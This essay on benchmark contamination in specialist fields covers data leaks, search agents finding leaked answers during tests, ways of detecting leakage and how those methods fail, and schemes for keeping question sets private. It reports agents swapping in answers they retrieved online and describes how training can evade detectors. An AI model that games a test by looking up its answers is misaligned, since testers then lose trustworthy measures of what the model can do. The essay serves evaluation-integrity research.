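Companies seldom publish their training data, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has trained on a specialist database. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders read 38 documents that report test results, such as the reports companies issue with new models. None fully explained whether a model could have trained on the material behind the questions, and only 11% mentioned the issue. Not knowing this matters little for a closed-book test about coins, but it makes a high score on restoring published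 inscriptions almost impossible to interpret.

### Questions that reach a developer

Many models run only on their developers' computers, so a tester has to send the questions there. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explains that testers want assurance that the developer isn't recording the questions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests models on abstract puzzles, requires developers to agree to keep no data. Its testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, still calls the puzzles sent to developers "semi-private" because some could leak over time. The foundation keeps another set that it doesn't send to these companies. For one version of the test, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists 120 puzzles in each set.

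Some developers insist on keeping some data. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic stores all prompts to and replies from Claude Fable 5 for 30 days to look for misuse, and says it doesn't train on them. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on the model under those terms.

A company may store test questions without training on them, and there seems to be no published case of a company training on questions it had logged in this way. But the foundation's caution makes even more sense for a small field, because even if the tester withholds the answers, anyone who has a question about a coin can look up the answer in the catalogue.

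Specialists who write both test questions and training data can also pass questions to a developer, perhaps just by writing about the same coins in both. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens. The ARC Prize Foundation requires staff and board members to disclose any interest in a company whose models it tests, and to stay out of decisions about that company's results.

### Search during the test

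A model that can search the web may find a test's answers online while taking the test. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, ran three of Perplexity's search agents on Humanity's Last Exam. For about 3.4% of the questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the exam from Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets. In some cases, an agent replaced its own answer with the one in the file. The exam's organisers had removed questions that were easy to search for, but this couldn't stop agents from finding copies that other people uploaded later.

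When Han and colleagues blocked the agents' access to Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15 percentage points. This lowered the score on the whole exam by only half a point, but the gap between leading models is sometimes that small. Answers may have leaked through other sites too. The agents' scores also fell when the researchers limited searches to pages from before the exam's release, which suggests that later pages had helped.

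Date limits on web searches are an unreliable safeguard because they depend on websites recording their dates correctly. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied date limits in forecasting tests and concluded that these limits aren't good enough. They recommend stronger safeguards or searching a saved copy of the web from a known date.

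*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much more leakage on medical tests, whose questions appear on many revision websites. For about 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, a test based on Indian medical entrance exams, the agent Tongyi Deep Research opened a page that contained both the question and its answer. Its provisional answer was correct 19% of the time just before it used such a page and 79% just after. The 19% figure is somewhat too low because the researchers counted a missing provisional answer as wrong.

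Finding an answer doesn't always raise the score much. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing the question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical test, MedQA. It scored 99% with search and 97% without.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also report that leakage inflated scores by up to 4% on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That figure seems too high, because the agent found explicit answers to only three of the questions, which could have added two points at most. The 4% matches the gap between the agent's score on all the questions and its score on the ones where no suspicious website appeared in the search results, but those questions may have been harder.

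One commercial agent, Valyu, found no leaked answers to the MedQA questions, probably because it searches curated sources such as the medical database PubMed. But on a test whose questions come from PubMed articles, its leakage rate was 78%. A coin test would have the same problem if the agent could open RPC, so search has to be off in a closed-book test. Turning it off also prevents the agent from exposing private questions by typing them into a search engine.

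Leakage can also run the other way, from a model's memory into a test of search. BrowseComp is meant to measure how well an agent finds information online, but The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the tasks with search switched off. Although that would be a strong result in a test of knowledge, it makes BrowseComp a less reliable measure of search.

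### How to detect leakage, and how detection fails

A *canary string* is a unique sequence of characters that test makers put in their files. Every item in *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics, has one ending in "do-not-train". Developers can use it to filter the test out of their training data, and a model that reproduces the string was almost certainly trained on the file. But *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that the method depends on developers' cooperation. It also fails if someone copies the questions without the string.

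#### Completing an item

Testers can instead show a model half of a question and ask for the rest. The model may guess the ending correctly, so *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looked for complete questions that weren't in the prompt. This can also mislead when questions are nearly identical, as in WinoGrande, a test of common sense made up of paired sentences that differ by one word. A model that sees one sentence can write the other. All four models reproduced 13–14% of WinoGrande, but the researchers don't treat this as evidence of leakage.

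Questions that a program writes from a catalogue have the same weakness. After five examples about which emperor appears on a coin, a model that has learned RPC could write a sixth that matches a test question, even if it was not trained on the test. The order of the questions is better evidence that a model was trained on the test file. If a test maker shuffles 300 questions, a model not trained on the file has less than a 1% chance of predicting which one comes next. Harmless spelling mistakes are also useful evidence. ERNIE and MiMo both reproduced "examble", a misspelling in the original HumanEval file.

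A model may have trained on the test even if it reproduces none of it. Checking for reproduced text also works best on base models, which many companies don't release.

#### Measuring confidence

Other methods look for signs that a model is unusually confident about text it has seen. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained small models on half the questions from six tests, then tried ten detection methods. They measured how often each method ranked a question the model had seen above one it hadn't, where guessing would give 50%. Several common methods scored about 73% at first, but all ten did worse after the models were trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. When they instead trained advanced reasoning models on the test questions as a final step, most methods scored close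 to guessing.

The reinforcement learning hid the leak but didn't remove its benefit. One model that had seen the test questions still averaged 45.6% after reinforcement learning on other questions, compared with 40.5% for a version that had never seen the test questions.

#### Rewording

If a model has memorised the wording of a question, changing the wording should lower its score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of a set of programming tasks but only 62.5% of the altered versions. The altered tasks may also have been harder, because the changes affected what the program had to do. A question about a coin's mint is easier to reword without changing its difficulty. But a developer can defeat this check by training a model on many versions of each question. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a fairly small model reached GPT-4's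 level after training on reworded test questions.

#### Comparing public and private questions

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, borrow an idea from cryptography, the one-time pad, a secret key that people use once and then discard. Every six months, their software makes private questions from new scientific preprints. The researchers test models on them, publish the questions and never use them as a private test again. They then compare each model's private score with its score on older public tests. For one pair of tests in the same subject, their measure is

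gap = 2 × (public score − private score) / (public score + private score)

A model that scores 80% in public and 40% in private has a gap of 0.67, which is the 40-point difference divided by the average score of 60. A large gap may mean only that the private task is harder, because the private questions ask models to put sentences in order, fill in missing sentences or choose the next passage, whereas the public tests mostly ask for knowledge or calculation. The team also limited replies to 50 tokens (words or parts of words), which probably cut off models that reason before answering. Phi-4-Reasoning scored 1–3% on putting sentences in order, where guessing among the four options would give 25%.

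A numismatist could make a fairer comparison by drawing 600 coin types at random from a catalogue, writing all the questions in the same way, and publishing only half of them. If a model then scored 72% on the public half and 60% on the private half, the 12-point gap would have a margin of error of about 7.5 points, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. If the gap later closed, the model might have learned more about coins, or the private half might also have leaked.

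### New discoveries as test questions

Small fields keep producing facts that no existing model can have learned. LPSN has grown by about 1,300 valid bacterial species names a year since 2020. Digital Watch's *New AI model, Aeneas, assists historians in interpreting Roman inscriptions* reports roughly 1,500 new Latin inscriptions a year. RPC has added around 2,000 coin types a year since April 2020. Each field would therefore produce enough new items for a 300-question test in the six months after a model's training ended.

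As with bacterial names, some information that is new to a database is already on the web. RPC's editors add many coins that museums or auction houses described long ago, and excavators may announce an inscription years before they publish its text. Test makers also have to rely on the developer's statement of when training ended.

An imaginary tombstone from Uthina in Tunisia shows what a new find can test. It reads *Dis Manibus sacrum. Quintus Iulius Felix vixit annis LXII*, meaning "Sacred to the spirits of the dead. Quintus Iulius Felix lived 62 years." An epigrapher first publishes it in June 2026, after the model's training ended in January.

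| Question | What the model may use | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| How old was Quintus Iulius Felix when he died, according to his tombstone from Uthina? | Nothing | Abstention |
| Which word is missing before *annis LXII*? | The rest of the inscription | Inference from a common formula |
| How old was Quintus Iulius Felix when he died, according to his tombstone from Uthina? | Web search | Search |

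None of these versions tests stored knowledge. In the closed-book version, the model can't have learned that the answer is 62, so it should answer "I don't know". A correct answer would be luck or a sign that the text had appeared earlier. The question leaves out the publication date, which would hint that the find is too recent. A program should also check that no other tombstone from Uthina has the same name, since the model might have learned about that one.

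#### Measuring how far guessing goes

New facts can still improve a test of stored knowledge by showing how often a model succeeds without any. Suppose a test gives the wording of an inscription and asks which province it came from. The model is right on 60% of inscriptions published long before its training ended, but also on 45% of new ones, which it can only have worked out from names and formulas. If *k* is the share of old inscriptions it remembers, *g* its success rate when it has to infer the answer and *a* its accuracy on the old ones, then

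*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *g*

Solving for *k* gives (*a* − *g*) / (1 − *g*), or (0.60 − 0.45) / 0.55, which is about 27%. The model seems to remember about a quarter of the old inscriptions, far below its 60% score. The calculation assumes that old and new inscriptions are equally easy to place. That may be wrong if the new ones come mostly from a few excavations, so the test maker should compare inscriptions of similar length, type and region.

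The new questions can also be reused later. Once developers have trained models on text from after June 2026, the question about Felix's age will test stored knowledge. Researchers could then count how many web pages mention the tombstone to see how much exposure a model needs to learn such a fact. They would have to keep the question itself private until then.

### Who should keep the private questions?

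A learned society is well suited to keep a held-out set, because its members know the field and it doesn't sell AI models. It could follow the example of the ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes the names of its donors, including AI companies, gives donors no access to the private puzzles, and has an independent academic panel review its methods.

Keeping questions private blocks only one kind of leak. Angulo and colleagues note that a model can still learn the underlying facts from public sources, get used to the style of the questions, or find answers during the test. Learning the facts is harmless in a test of knowledge, but the other two aren't.

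Secrecy also prevents outsiders from correcting the answers. FutureHouse and the Qwen team could find faults in Humanity's Last Exam because its questions were public. If a society had kept all 2,500 questions private, most of those errors would probably remain. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) counts such correction among the main advantages of open tests. This risk is greater in a small field, where the society's reviewers may share the same mistakes. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) adds that closed tests make it harder to understand why a score has changed, and that developers can still try many versions in private and announce only the best result.

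Publishing half the questions is a common compromise. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites FACTS Grounding, a Google test that does this so outsiders can reproduce part of the result and compare the two halves. But they still can't check the private answers.

For fields with a large catalogue, it would be better to keep the questions private only until the test is over. The society would save a dated copy of the catalogue and use a program and a secret random number to draw 300 entries. Before testing began, the society would publish a *hash* of the questions and answers, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter. *MedPhysBench* uses hashes in this way and can generate new questions from a new secret key if the old ones leak. The society would then test every model in the same week and publish the questions,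 answers and replies. Anyone could recalculate the hash to confirm that the questions and answers had not changed, and specialists could challenge the answer key.

RPC has enough types for more than 200 such tests without repeating a type. A 30-day storage rule like Anthropic's would also matter much less, because the questions would soon be public. The main drawback is that models from different years would be harder to compare. Each year's models would answer a different sample, so small differences between years could be due to chance.
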